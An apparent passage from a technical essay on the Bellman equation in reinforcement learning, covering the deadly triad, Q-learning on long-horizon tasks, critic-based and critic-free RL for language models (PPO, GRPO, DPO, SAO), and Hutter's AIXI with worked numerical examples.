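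For each state, TD learning changes each weight by the step size times the state's error times the number that multiplies the weight in the state's formula. With a step size of 0.01 and one update for every state, w₁ to w₆ each rise by 0.01 × 8.88 × 2, or about 0.18. All seven updates change w₈, which rises by about 0.53, and w₇ hardly changes. The values of the first six states therefore rise to 3.9, closer to their original target. But w₈ is doubled in the seventh state's formula, so that state's value rises to 13.1 and the target moves up to 12.9. The error for the first six states therefore grows from 8.88 to 9.04.

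| Sweeps through all states | Value of each of the first six states | Value of the seventh state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 241 | 295 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 |

The values grow without limit, and a smaller step size only slows the growth. The calculation uses the exact expected result of every move, so chance does not cause the growth. The method is dynamic programming with weights in place of a table, the combination Bellman and Dreyfus had suggested in 1959.

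The trouble comes from updating all the states equally often. An agent following the policy would spend nearly all its time in the seventh state, where the error is negative and each update lowers the values. A sweep through every state instead makes six updates that raise the values and one that lowers them.

### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto later called the three ingredients of this failure the *deadly triad*: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Removing any one of them can prevent the failure. If the values were stored in a table, raising the first six would not change the seventh. An agent that learned from complete returns would have a fixed target of zero. An agent that learned only from its own behaviour would update the seventh state often enough to bring the values down.

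| Program | Bootstraps when learning values? | Learns off-policy? | Did a theorem cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Yes | No | No, because it used a neural network |
| DQN | Yes | Yes | No, and it had the whole triad |
| AlphaZero | No, it learned from final results | Slightly, from recent games | No, because it used a neural network |

All three used function approximation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) calls it perhaps surprising that so many algorithms successfully combine the triad's three ingredients, citing DQN as an example. A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it will fail on problems people care about.

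The theorems also limit the errors in the values, which matter less than they seem to because a player only needs to rank the available moves correctly. Tesauro found that TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although choosing between good moves often depended on much smaller differences. The program could still choose well because the positions it was comparing were very similar, so its errors were similar too. If two moves are worth 0.10 and 0.07 and the network estimates 0.22 and 0.19, it still picks the better one.

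Negative results may even have slowed the field. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy had also constructed a case where TD learning diverged with a nonlinear approximator. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, most research then focused for some time on linear methods, which have better guarantees. TD-Gammon had already succeeded with a nonlinear network. Researchers who trusted the theorems over that result avoided the approach that later worked best, although they also lacked the computing power that DQN had.

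Later proofs supported part of what DQN's builders had found by experiment. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved that a target network could make several divergent algorithms converge, including a form of Q-learning. They had to change how the target network was updated and add a penalty on large weights, and their proofs cover weighted sums but not deep networks.

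### What would practitioners have found anyway?

A practitioner could argue that all three programs would have appeared without Bellman. Samuel and Sutton found their learning rules without him, and looking ahead in a game tree is older than reinforcement learning. The main changes between Samuel's checkers program and AlphaZero were faster computers and better neural networks, and dynamic programming contributed to neither.

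This argument is convincing for TD-Gammon, fairly convincing for AlphaZero, and weaker for DQN. For thirty years, researchers working by trial and error did not find a rule for learning the best policy's action values from any sufficiently varied experience. Watkins found one within two years of reading Bellman and Dreyfus. Lin found it independently, but by then ideas from dynamic programming were already reaching the field.

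The theory also made failures easier to understand. Values explode in Baird's example because of a combination of three ingredients. A programmer who had never heard of the Bellman equation would probably blame the features, the step size or bad luck instead. A programmer who knows the cause can see what to change, even if no theorem guarantees that the change will work.

The algorithms and the vocabulary therefore seem to have mattered more than the guarantees. Practitioners used methods without waiting for proofs, and the proofs mostly covered simpler methods than the ones they used. But Bellman's equation gave them a definite goal and a way to tell what had gone wrong when they didn't reach it.

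### Does Q-learning scale?

Researchers are now using it to explain why Q-learning has trouble with long tasks. In his 2025 essay, Park observed that reinforcement learning's biggest successes had come from methods that learn from fresh experience, including AlphaZero and the training of language models. Q-learning can reuse old data, which would be very valuable in robotics, where experience is slow and expensive to collect. But Park knew of no Q-learning success on a similar scale.

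He attributes this to errors accumulating as Q-learning passes them back from later estimates to earlier ones. If every target is too high by 0.01, the error in the earliest values can build up to 0.01/(1 − γ). That is 0.1 when γ = 0.9 but 10 when γ = 0.999, and an agent needs a discount factor about that high to give much weight to events a thousand steps away.

Park and colleagues tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) on simulated tasks that could take a thousand steps or more, such as moving blocks, solving puzzles and steering a humanoid through a maze. To rule out other explanations, they gave the agents exact information about the state and datasets of up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual size. None of the standard methods solved all the tasks, and many stopped improving well short of success. Larger networks and longer training did not fix the problem.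 The only change that helped throughout was reducing how many times one estimate depended on another, for example by using the rewards from several steps before bootstrapping.

Watkins's thesis had already shown why this should help. With γ = 0.999, a one-step target reduces the largest possible error in its expected value by only 0.1%, while a 50-step target reduces it by about 5%. But his result assumed that the agent was following the policy being evaluated, and old data often comes from a worse one. If a factory's records show the owner leaving a Worn machine running for ten periods, a ten-step target will include the poor earnings from all ten, even though a better owner would have repaired it after the first.

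Two methods from 2026 try to get the benefits of long targets without this drawback. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* uses the fact, which follows from the Bellman optimality equation, that on average no recorded series of actions can do better than the best policy would from the same starting point. The recorded rewards, plus the value of the state they led to, therefore set a minimum for the value at the start, and the method penalizes estimates that fall below it. On the longest maze in the test suite, it succeeded 75.7% of the time. Ordinary one-step learning solved none of the maze's five tasks, and using longer targets alone stopped helping after four steps. When outcomes depend on chance, however, a single lucky run can set the minimum too high.

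In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead check at each step whether the target should keep following the recorded actions. They sample several actions similar to those in the data and score them with the critic. If the recorded action scores at least as high as the best of these, the target continues along the recorded path. Otherwise, it falls back to a one-step target. This method also did better than earlier ones on long tasks.

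*RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) proposed a more radical change, repeatedly splitting a long path in half and combining the values of the parts. A path of 1,000 steps then needs about ten rounds of combination instead of a chain of 1,000 estimates. This replaces TD learning, but it is still dynamic programming in the broad sense because it solves a large problem by combining stored solutions to smaller ones.

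Besides handling longer tasks, scaling can mean using more data, more computation or larger networks. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found that small experiments could be used to predict how much data and computation Q-learning and similar methods would need in larger ones, although its models were fairly small. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) found that larger networks suffered less from learning the errors in their own targets.

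Robotics is a more practical test. The usual way to train a walking robot in simulation is PPO, a policy gradient method that learns from fresh experience. The main alternatives, SAC and TD3, use the Bellman equation to train a critic on stored experience. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) used tuned versions of both in place of PPO because they can reuse data. *FlashSAC* (2026) used a larger network and far fewer updates. It beat PPO across a range of simulated tasks and cut the training time for a real walking humanoid from hours to minutes.

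Without such changes, PPO can still outperform SAC and TD3. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to imitate 13 recorded movements, with 65 runs for each method and a shared file of settings. PPO reached an average return of about 1,530, compared with 1,260 for SAC and 1,080 for TD3. SAC and FlashSAC use the same Bellman equation, so the engineering around it probably explains why FlashSAC beat PPO and SAC lost.

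## How much does training language models by reinforcement rely on Bellman equations?

A language model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its developers then usually finish training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. A solution to a mathematics problem might earn 1 if the final result is right and 0 otherwise, while a second model trained on people's preferences might score a conversational reply. Q-learning has had almost no part in this training. Researchers routinely describe the process as an MDP, but much of it works without a Bellman equation.

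### Text as a Markov decision process

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the standard description of reinforcement learning for language models. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition adds that token to the text, so it involves no chance. The reward is usually zero until the answer ends, and the discount factor is usually 1 because every answer has a finite length. The policy is the language model, which gives a probability to every possible next token.

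Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model has written "340 +". If the next token is "68", the new state is the same text followed by "68". The Markov condition holds automatically, because the state contains the whole history.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the value of a state is the probability that the model will finish correctly from there. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) V(s followed by a)

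where π(a | s) is the probability of writing token a next. Say the model writes "68" with probability 0.9 and then finishes correctly 95% of the time. Otherwise it writes "78", and notices and corrects the slip 15% of the time. The value of the text before that token is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87.

The Bellman equation holds for language models, but several features of text make it easy to do without. A developer knows exactly what adding a token does, whereas the factory owner had to find out how often machines wear out. An action value is the value of the longer text, so there is little need to store action values separately, as Q-learning does. There are also no intermediate rewards to add up, so every state in an answer has the same return, the final reward.

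Dynamic programming saves the most work when many paths lead to the same state. In text generation, the state is the text so far, so only one path leads to each state. Although a neural network can generalize from one text to a similar one, a stored value is rarely useful again for exactly the same state.

Developers can also restart a language model from any point in a text, whereas a robot can't return to the exact moment before it stumbled. If the model continues the same unfinished text a hundred times, the proportion of continuations that reach a correct answer estimates that text's value. This estimate doesn't depend on any other value estimate, so it involves no bootstrapping.

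### PPO and the critic that cancels out

Most methods train the model with a policy gradient. The model writes an answer, and training makes each of its tokens more or less likely according to the token's *advantage*, which measures how much better things turned out than expected at that point. The weights move in the direction

Σ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where Aₜ is the advantage of token t and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the token more likely.

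The simplest version of REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses the return in place of the advantage. This gives updates that are right on average but noisy. If the model already answers a question correctly 90% of the time, another correct answer should change it very little. Subtracting a *baseline* of 0.9 leaves 0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. This doesn't change the average direction of the update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which token the model chose.

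*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT in 2022, gets its baseline from a critic. It also limits how much one round of training can gain by changing a token's probability. To calculate advantages, PPO normally uses a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The method starts from the TD error at each token, δₜ, which is the reward plus the discounted next estimate, minus the present one. It adds up the present error and all later ones, with smaller weights for those further away:

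Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage depends on the critic. Suppose an answer has three tokens and earns a reward of 1. The critic's estimate is 0.5 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.4 before the third. With γ = 1, the advantages are as follows.

| Token | Critic's estimate before it | TD error | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
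|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With λ = 0, the second token gets the blame for a fall in the critic's estimate, even though the answer was correct. This is bootstrapping, and it is only as good as the critic. With λ = 1, the first token's advantage is

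(0.7 − 0.5) + (0.4 − 0.7) + (1 − 0.4) = 1 − 0.5

The later estimates cancel, leaving the observed reward minus the critic's estimate at the start. The same thing happens for any answer, however long:

Aₜ = R − V(sₜ)

where R is the final reward. The critic is now only a baseline. A bad estimate makes training noisier but doesn't push it in the wrong direction on average. If the developers also train the critic to predict final rewards, instead of its own later estimates, nothing in the procedure uses a Bellman equation.

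The choice of λ matters a great deal in long answers. With λ = 0.99, the observed reward has a weight of about 37% in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end, but only about 0.004% for a token 1,000 places before it, so training on the early parts of a long answer depends almost entirely on the critic.

In a comparison accompanying *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), PPO did much worse than a method without a critic when λ was 0.95, but nearly as well when λ was 1. Qi, Zhou and Lee found a similar problem in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly 100%. Standard PPO collapsed even with λ = 1. After they changed the rule that limits each update, training was stable with λ = 1 but not with λ = 0.99.

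Part of the trouble came from training the critic on its own estimates for later steps. Because its targets contained its own predictions, the critic soon matched them almost perfectly, but training remained unstable. Samuel had guarded against a similar problem in his checkers program. Qi and his colleagues instead trained the critic on final rewards and kept its estimates between 0 and 1, the range of possible rewards. Training was then stable even with λ = 0.99.

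### GRPO: four answers and no critic

The Chinese company DeepSeek removed the critic altogether. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times and the average score of the group is the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model answers a question four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Some programs use a different formula for the standard deviation, which gives advantages of about ±0.87; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention affects the estimate.) Training then makes every token in the first and fourth answers more likely and every token in the other two less likely. If all four answers had scored the same, all the advantages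 would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

The average of 0.5 is an estimate of the prompt's value. GRPO therefore still uses Bellman's concept of value, but only for one state, and it estimates that value by averaging the rewards of sampled answers. It does not need a Bellman equation, which relates the values of different states.

GRPO also treats every token in an answer alike. If the second answer reasoned correctly for 900 tokens and then made an arithmetic mistake, training discourages the good reasoning as much as the mistake. Michie's matchboxes had the same weakness, and the misplaced credit and blame should average out over enough attempts, as it did there.

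This crude method worked very well on mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that was trained by sampling 16 answers to each question and rewarding correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The open-source community then largely abandoned critics, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues explain that a critic is often a full-sized language model, which doubles the memory needed, and that it was easy to replace by sampling more answers.

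### DPO: a Bellman equation after the fact

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without sampled answers as well. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Its derivation starts from an ordinary reward-maximization problem with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x and answer y, the aim is to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

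where r is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best policy, this quantity must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than another, moving a little probability to the first would raise the average. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives the formula in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025):

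π∗(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers. The starting model gives the first a probability of 80% and the second 20%, the rewards are 0 and 1, and β = 0.5. The second answer's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, before both are scaled to add up to 1. The best policy gives the first answer about 35% and the second 65%.

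The same formula also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π∗(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. In the example, the difference between the two rewards is 0.5 × [log(0.65/0.20) − log(0.35/0.80)], or about 1. The trained model's probabilities therefore determine how much better one answer is than another, and no separate reward model is needed.

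DPO uses this to fit the model directly to people's choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula, converts the difference in reward between two answers into the probability that a person will prefer one of them. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the probability that a person will prefer it is 73%. Training adjusts the language model until the reward differences implied by its probabilities match the recorded preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes this as training without reinforcement learning. DPO treats a whole answer as a single action, so there is no next state and no Bellman equation.

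A year later, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, found one by treating each token as an action. With the penalty included and no discounting, the optimal action values satisfy

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π₀(a | s) + V∗(s′)

V∗(s) = β log Σ exp( Q∗(s, a)/β )

with V∗ equal to zero once the answer has ended. This is a *soft* Bellman equation. The second line replaces Bellman's maximum with a smooth version that also gives some weight to worse actions. As β shrinks to zero, it approaches the ordinary maximum. The best policy then satisfies

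β log π∗(a | s) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s)

so the log-probability of each token, multiplied by β, is its advantage in this soft sense. Adding up the rewards over an answer makes the values between tokens cancel, just as they did in PPO with λ = 1. Only the value of the prompt is left, and that cancels too when both answers start from the same prompt. The result is the DPO loss again.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward function. This is true of any model, even a badly trained one, and the reward function may be strange, so the result doesn't mean that DPO training carries out dynamic programming. But the token-level account is useful in practice. It predicts that a DPO-trained model's probabilities contain information about how an unfinished answer will turn out, and Rafailov and colleagues did get better answers by keeping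 several likely continuations at each step instead of one.

### Why researchers are bringing critics back

Critics are easiest to replace when answers are short and take little compute to generate. But many language models now work as agents that run commands, read the results and continue for dozens of turns. The state is still the text so far, but some of that text now comes from outside the model, so the next state is no longer just the current text plus the model's next token. Restarting from the middle of a task can be impractical or impossible, and a single score at the end has to serve as the training signal for tens of thousands of tokens.

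*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a critic-based method for such tasks. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and by then the model may have changed. SAO trains on a single attempt at each task as soon as that attempt finishes. The critic learns from final rewards, but the advantages still use some bootstrapping. SAO sets λ according to the length of the attempt, so that the observed reward keeps a weight of about half even for the first token.

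SAO also changes the TD error to handle text the model did not write. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.6 when an agent finishes typing a command. The command produces an error message, and the estimate is 0.3 when the agent starts its next command. SAO skips the tokens of the message and assigns the drop of 0.3 to the end of the first command. The agent therefore gets immediate feedback on a bad command, as the pole balancer did from its critic in 1983.

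Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, SAO raised the success rate from 23.0% to 29.8%, while GRPO with the same safeguards against outdated data reached 27.0%. On the 2025 AIME, with a programming tool, SAO scored 97.3% and GRPO 93.5%. When they replaced SAO's critic with a running average of recent rewards for each problem, the score fell to 79.8%. SAO was also used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

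Other groups have reported gains from better critics:

- Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, used a critic to train a 32-billion-parameter model and beat GRPO on the 2024 AIME.
- Qi and colleagues matched or beat a group-based method with one answer per question instead of 16, using the same total number of answers. Their largest models had 30 billion parameters.
- *SPPO* (2026) uses a critic that estimates only how likely the model is to solve the whole problem. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its average score on mathematics tests was 48.1, against 47.1 for GRPO. A critic of that size was also enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model.
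- Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, had the critic reason in words before estimating a value, and did better than methods with ordinary critics or none.
- *EasyPPO* (2026) made critics more stable in coding, mathematics and multi-turn search, partly by correcting for the fact that some tasks have much noisier returns than others.
- *VETTA* (2026) estimates separate values for whole turns and single tokens, and had a higher overall success rate than methods with and without critics on four tests of agents.

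A language model can act as its own critic, without a separate trained network. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the model review a finished attempt and judge which steps had mattered. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this improved on GRPO's success rate by 7.7% in a simulated online shop and 13.8% in a set of household tasks described in text.

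These results don't settle how much the Bellman equation helps. For example, SPPO's critic estimates only the value of the prompt, so its gain over GRPO doesn't come from bootstrapping. Wei and colleagues also point out that most comparisons use a single batch size (the number of attempts that go into each update) and a narrow set of tasks.

They varied both in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO usually did better than GRPO with small batches, and GRPO matched it with larger ones. In command-line tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points with batches of 128 and 512 attempts, and the methods tied with 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts did as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. The command-line results come from one training run for each setting, so small differences mean little.

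A trade-off that Schulman and colleagues described in 2015 explains this. More attempts average out noise, but they can't remove bias from a faulty critic. In mathematics, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO once batches reached 1,024 answers, but only tied with lightly bootstrapped PPO. On simulated control tasks, removing bootstrapping from lightly bootstrapped PPO made almost no difference. Much of the critic's benefit therefore seems to come from its use as a baseline. Heavy bootstrapping did help in mathematics with very small batches, where it was among the most efficient ways to reach a given accuracy.

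### Training a language model as a Q-function

A few researchers use Bellman equations much more directly. Yang and colleagues list several value-based methods, some of which train a separate Q-function to steer a language model's choice of tokens. In *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues instead use the model's own *logits*, the scores it gives each possible token before converting them into probabilities. They treat the logits as soft action values and train them to satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

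If they did this one token at a time, nearly every equation would have a reward of zero. They therefore add up the errors over the whole answer before squaring the total. Most of the values cancel once more, and training tries to make these two quantities equal:

logit of the first token + log-probabilities of the later tokens

reward/β + log-probability of the answer under the starting model

If a correct answer has too low a probability, the first quantity is too small, and training raises it. The method needs no critic and can learn from another model's answers. Yuan and colleagues proved that it comes close to the best policy under certain conditions, including enough suitable data and a model that can represent the right values. Because it minimizes one fixed error, it avoids the repeated updates toward its own estimates that make the deadly triad dangerous.

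They tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model and four answers per question, it averaged 45.4%, compared with 44.1% for GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 30.5%, compared with 28.9% for GRPO. With one answer per question, it did slightly worse than PPO on the AIME but equalled or beat it on the other five sets, and used a third less memory. The gains are modest, and the answers were at most about 2,000 tokens long. The method also relies on deterministic transitions, so tasks in which an agent's environment responds unpredictably would be a harder test.

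### What is still in use

| Method | Does it learn values? | Where does a Bellman equation enter? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with λ below 1 | Yes, with a critic | In the advantages, and sometimes in the critic's targets |
| PPO with λ = 1 and a critic trained on final rewards | Yes, as a baseline | Nowhere |
| GRPO | No | Nowhere |
| DPO | No | Only in a later interpretation |
| SAO | Yes, with a critic | In the advantages |
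| Trajectory Bellman residual minimization | Yes, in the model's logits | In the training objective |

Nearly all of this work uses the language of MDPs, and advantages and baselines are differences between values in Bellman's sense. Bootstrapped updates are much less common. Yang and colleagues found that most methods learn from complete answers, and that nobody had yet trained a language model in the style of SAC, where the policy learns directly from a critic's action values. One obstacle is the number of actions, since a model may choose from 150,000 tokens at every step.

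Developers could probably have reached GRPO from Williams's 1992 method without knowing the Bellman equation. SAO is harder to imagine without TD errors, and its advantages over GRPO appear on the long, expensive tasks that developers increasingly care about. We don't know how far this applies to the strongest models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published their full training recipes. GLM-5.2 is evidence that bootstrapping is used in training at least one very large model.

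## How does AIXI extend Bellman's equation to an unknown world?

The Bellman equation requires a list of states and the probability of every move between them. Unlike the factory owner, an agent in an unfamiliar world has neither. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter proposed replacing the state with the agent's entire history, and the transition probabilities with a weighted average of all computable worlds. The agent, AIXI, then plans as if that average were the real world.

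### Histories in place of states

In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its *history* is the full record of actions and percepts so far. An *environment* is any rule that gives the probability of the next percept, given the history and the latest action.

If the agent knows the environment, which Hutter calls μ, the Bellman optimality equation hardly changes:

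V∗(h) = max over a of Σ μ(e | h, a) [ r + V∗(hae) ]

Here h is the history, e is a possible next percept containing the reward r, and hae is the history one cycle later. The sum is over all possible percepts. Hutter's agent runs for a fixed number of cycles, so the equation has no discount factor, though later versions of the theory often use one.

The Markov condition holds automatically because the state is the whole history, just as a language model's state can be all the text so far. If a machine wears out faster with age, the owner doesn't need to add its age to the state, because the history already includes the time of the last repair. The environment's rules can change over time, and parts of the environment can stay hidden. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) claimed nothing new for this step, calling it the essence of sequential decision theory in a new form.

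The drawback is that no state ever comes up twice. Watkins and Dayan's guarantee for Q-learning holds only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, but here it can try only one action in each state, and only once. Even with two actions and two possible percepts, there are more than a trillion histories of 20 cycles. Hutter had in mind an agent with a video camera and a life of about four billion cycles, which is far too short for it to see every possible image. Such an agent can't learn a separate value for each history, so it needs some assumption about what it can infer from one history about another.

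### Planning with two possible worlds

Suppose an agent knows it is in one of two environments, and gives the first a weight of 2/3 and the second 1/3. It has two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B always gives a reward of 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second.

With one step left, lever B gives 1/3 on average, so the agent pulls A. With three steps left, it should try B first. If B gives 1, the agent knows it is in the second environment and pulls B twice more, for a total of 3. If B gives 0, it switches to A and collects 1 in the remaining two steps. This plan averages 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1, or about 1.67, while pulling A three times gives 1.5.

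| Steps left | Best total if the agent pulls A first | Best total if it pulls B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 6.17 | 6.33 |

This agent tries B because the Bellman equation includes the value of acting on what it learns. It therefore explores without the separate exploration rule that a designer has to add to Q-learning.

Learning doesn't need a separate rule either. The agent plans with the *mixture* of the two environments, in which the probability of any series of percepts is the weighted average of its probabilities in each. In the mixture, the probability that B pays 1 on the first pull is 1/3, and the probability that it pays 1 on both of the first two pulls is also 1/3. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 1, so once B has paid, it is certain to pay again. The agent thus applies Bayes' rule just by calculating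 conditional probabilities in the mixture.

### A prior over every computable world

Bellman and Kalaba could have solved the lever problem in 1959. Like AIXI, their decision-maker started with a prior and planned for everything it might observe, but somebody had to supply the possible worlds and their weights. AIXI's prior includes every environment that a computer program could generate and gives simpler environments more weight.

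Measuring simplicity requires choosing a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine print the string. A short program can print a million ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have to be at least about as long as the results. Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) credits the idea to three people who arrived at it independently: Ray Solomonoff, who was studying induction in 1964; Andrei Kolmogorov, who was studying information in 1965; and Gregory Chaitin, who was studying randomness in 1966.

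Solomonoff based a prior on program length. A program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1 because any three coin tosses begin with exactly one of them. The *Solomonoff prior* of a series of observations is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with that series.

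The weights in the lever example would arise if the second environment needed a program one bit longer than the first. For example, programs of 50 and 51 bits have weights in the ratio 2 to 1, which become 2/3 and 1/3 when scaled to add up to 1.

Solomonoff proved that predictions made with this prior approach the true probabilities in any computable world. For a sequence of zeros and ones, the expected sum of squared errors over an infinite future is at most about 0.35 times the complexity of the world's rules, plus a constant. If the rules fit into 100 bits, the predicted probability will be off by 0.1 or more at most about 3,500 times in expectation, leaving the constant aside. The predictor doesn't have to be given the rules in advance, as long as some program generates them.

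### The formula

AIXI uses the same weights for programs that take actions as input and produce percepts. In cycle k, it chooses

next action = arg max over aₖ, Σ over eₖ, max over aₖ₊₁, Σ over eₖ₊₁, … , max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of

(rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k, m | The present cycle and the last one |
| aₖ, eₖ, rₖ | The action, percept and reward in cycle k |
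| q | A program that, given all the actions from cycle 1 to m, outputs exactly these percepts, including those the agent has already received |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| arg max | The action that gives the largest result |

The last sum is the total weight of the programs that agree with the agent's past and with one imagined future. The formula multiplies this weight by the total reward in that future. It then works back from cycle m to the present, summing over the percepts the agent might receive and taking the maximum over the actions it might choose. Samuel's checkers program searched in much the same way, but it assumed its opponent would choose the reply that was worst for the program, whereas AIXI averages over the possible replies.

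*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's learning as elimination. When a program's output disagrees with a percept, the program drops out of the sum, and the remaining programs have a larger share of the total weight. If lever B gives a reward of 0, every program that predicted a reward of 1 drops out. An environment that involves chance appears in the sum as many separate programs, each of which encodes one sequence of chance outcomes.

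Writing ξ for the mixture of all these programs, the same calculation becomes a Bellman equation:

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) [ r + V(hae) ]

The two forms agree if the world is certain to last until cycle m. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) define AIXI compactly as the optimal policy in the mixture. Hutter preferred the longer formula because a recursion over states is less natural when no state occurs twice.

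AIXI's definition treats the agent as separate from its world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) aim to remove this assumption in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

### In what sense is AIXI optimal?

Hutter's main claim in 2003, which he did not present as a theorem, was "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". AIXI is optimal by its own standard, since no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed this average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

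Stronger results are hard to get because acting is harder than predicting. Suppose a combination lock has 30 binary digits and rewards an agent only for the right combination. A universal predictor makes at most about 42 errors on a fixed sequence generated by a 30-bit program. But any agent facing the lock, whatever its strategy, may have to try almost all of the billion or so combinations, because each failure rules out only one.

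Some mistakes are also permanent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the example of two worlds in which the first action determines every later reward. In one, action 0 leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, and action 1 leads to "hell", where it is always 0. In the other, the actions are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, it ends up in hell in one of the two worlds, so no agent can come close to the best result in every environment.

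Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy has this property, even one that always does nothing. Any rival to the do-nothing policy must act at some point. Some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing at that point and 0 forever if it acts. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

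A more useful theorem shows that as AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of how much reward that policy will bring converges to the true value. It may still be wrong about actions it doesn't take. For example, an agent that pulls only lever A will eventually predict A's rewards correctly, but it may never learn what lever B gives.

Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent of this kind approaches the best possible reward in some restricted classes of environment. One such class is the *ergodic* MDPs, in which the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. Here the mixture covers only those MDPs instead of every computable world, and the agent has to look further and further ahead over time.

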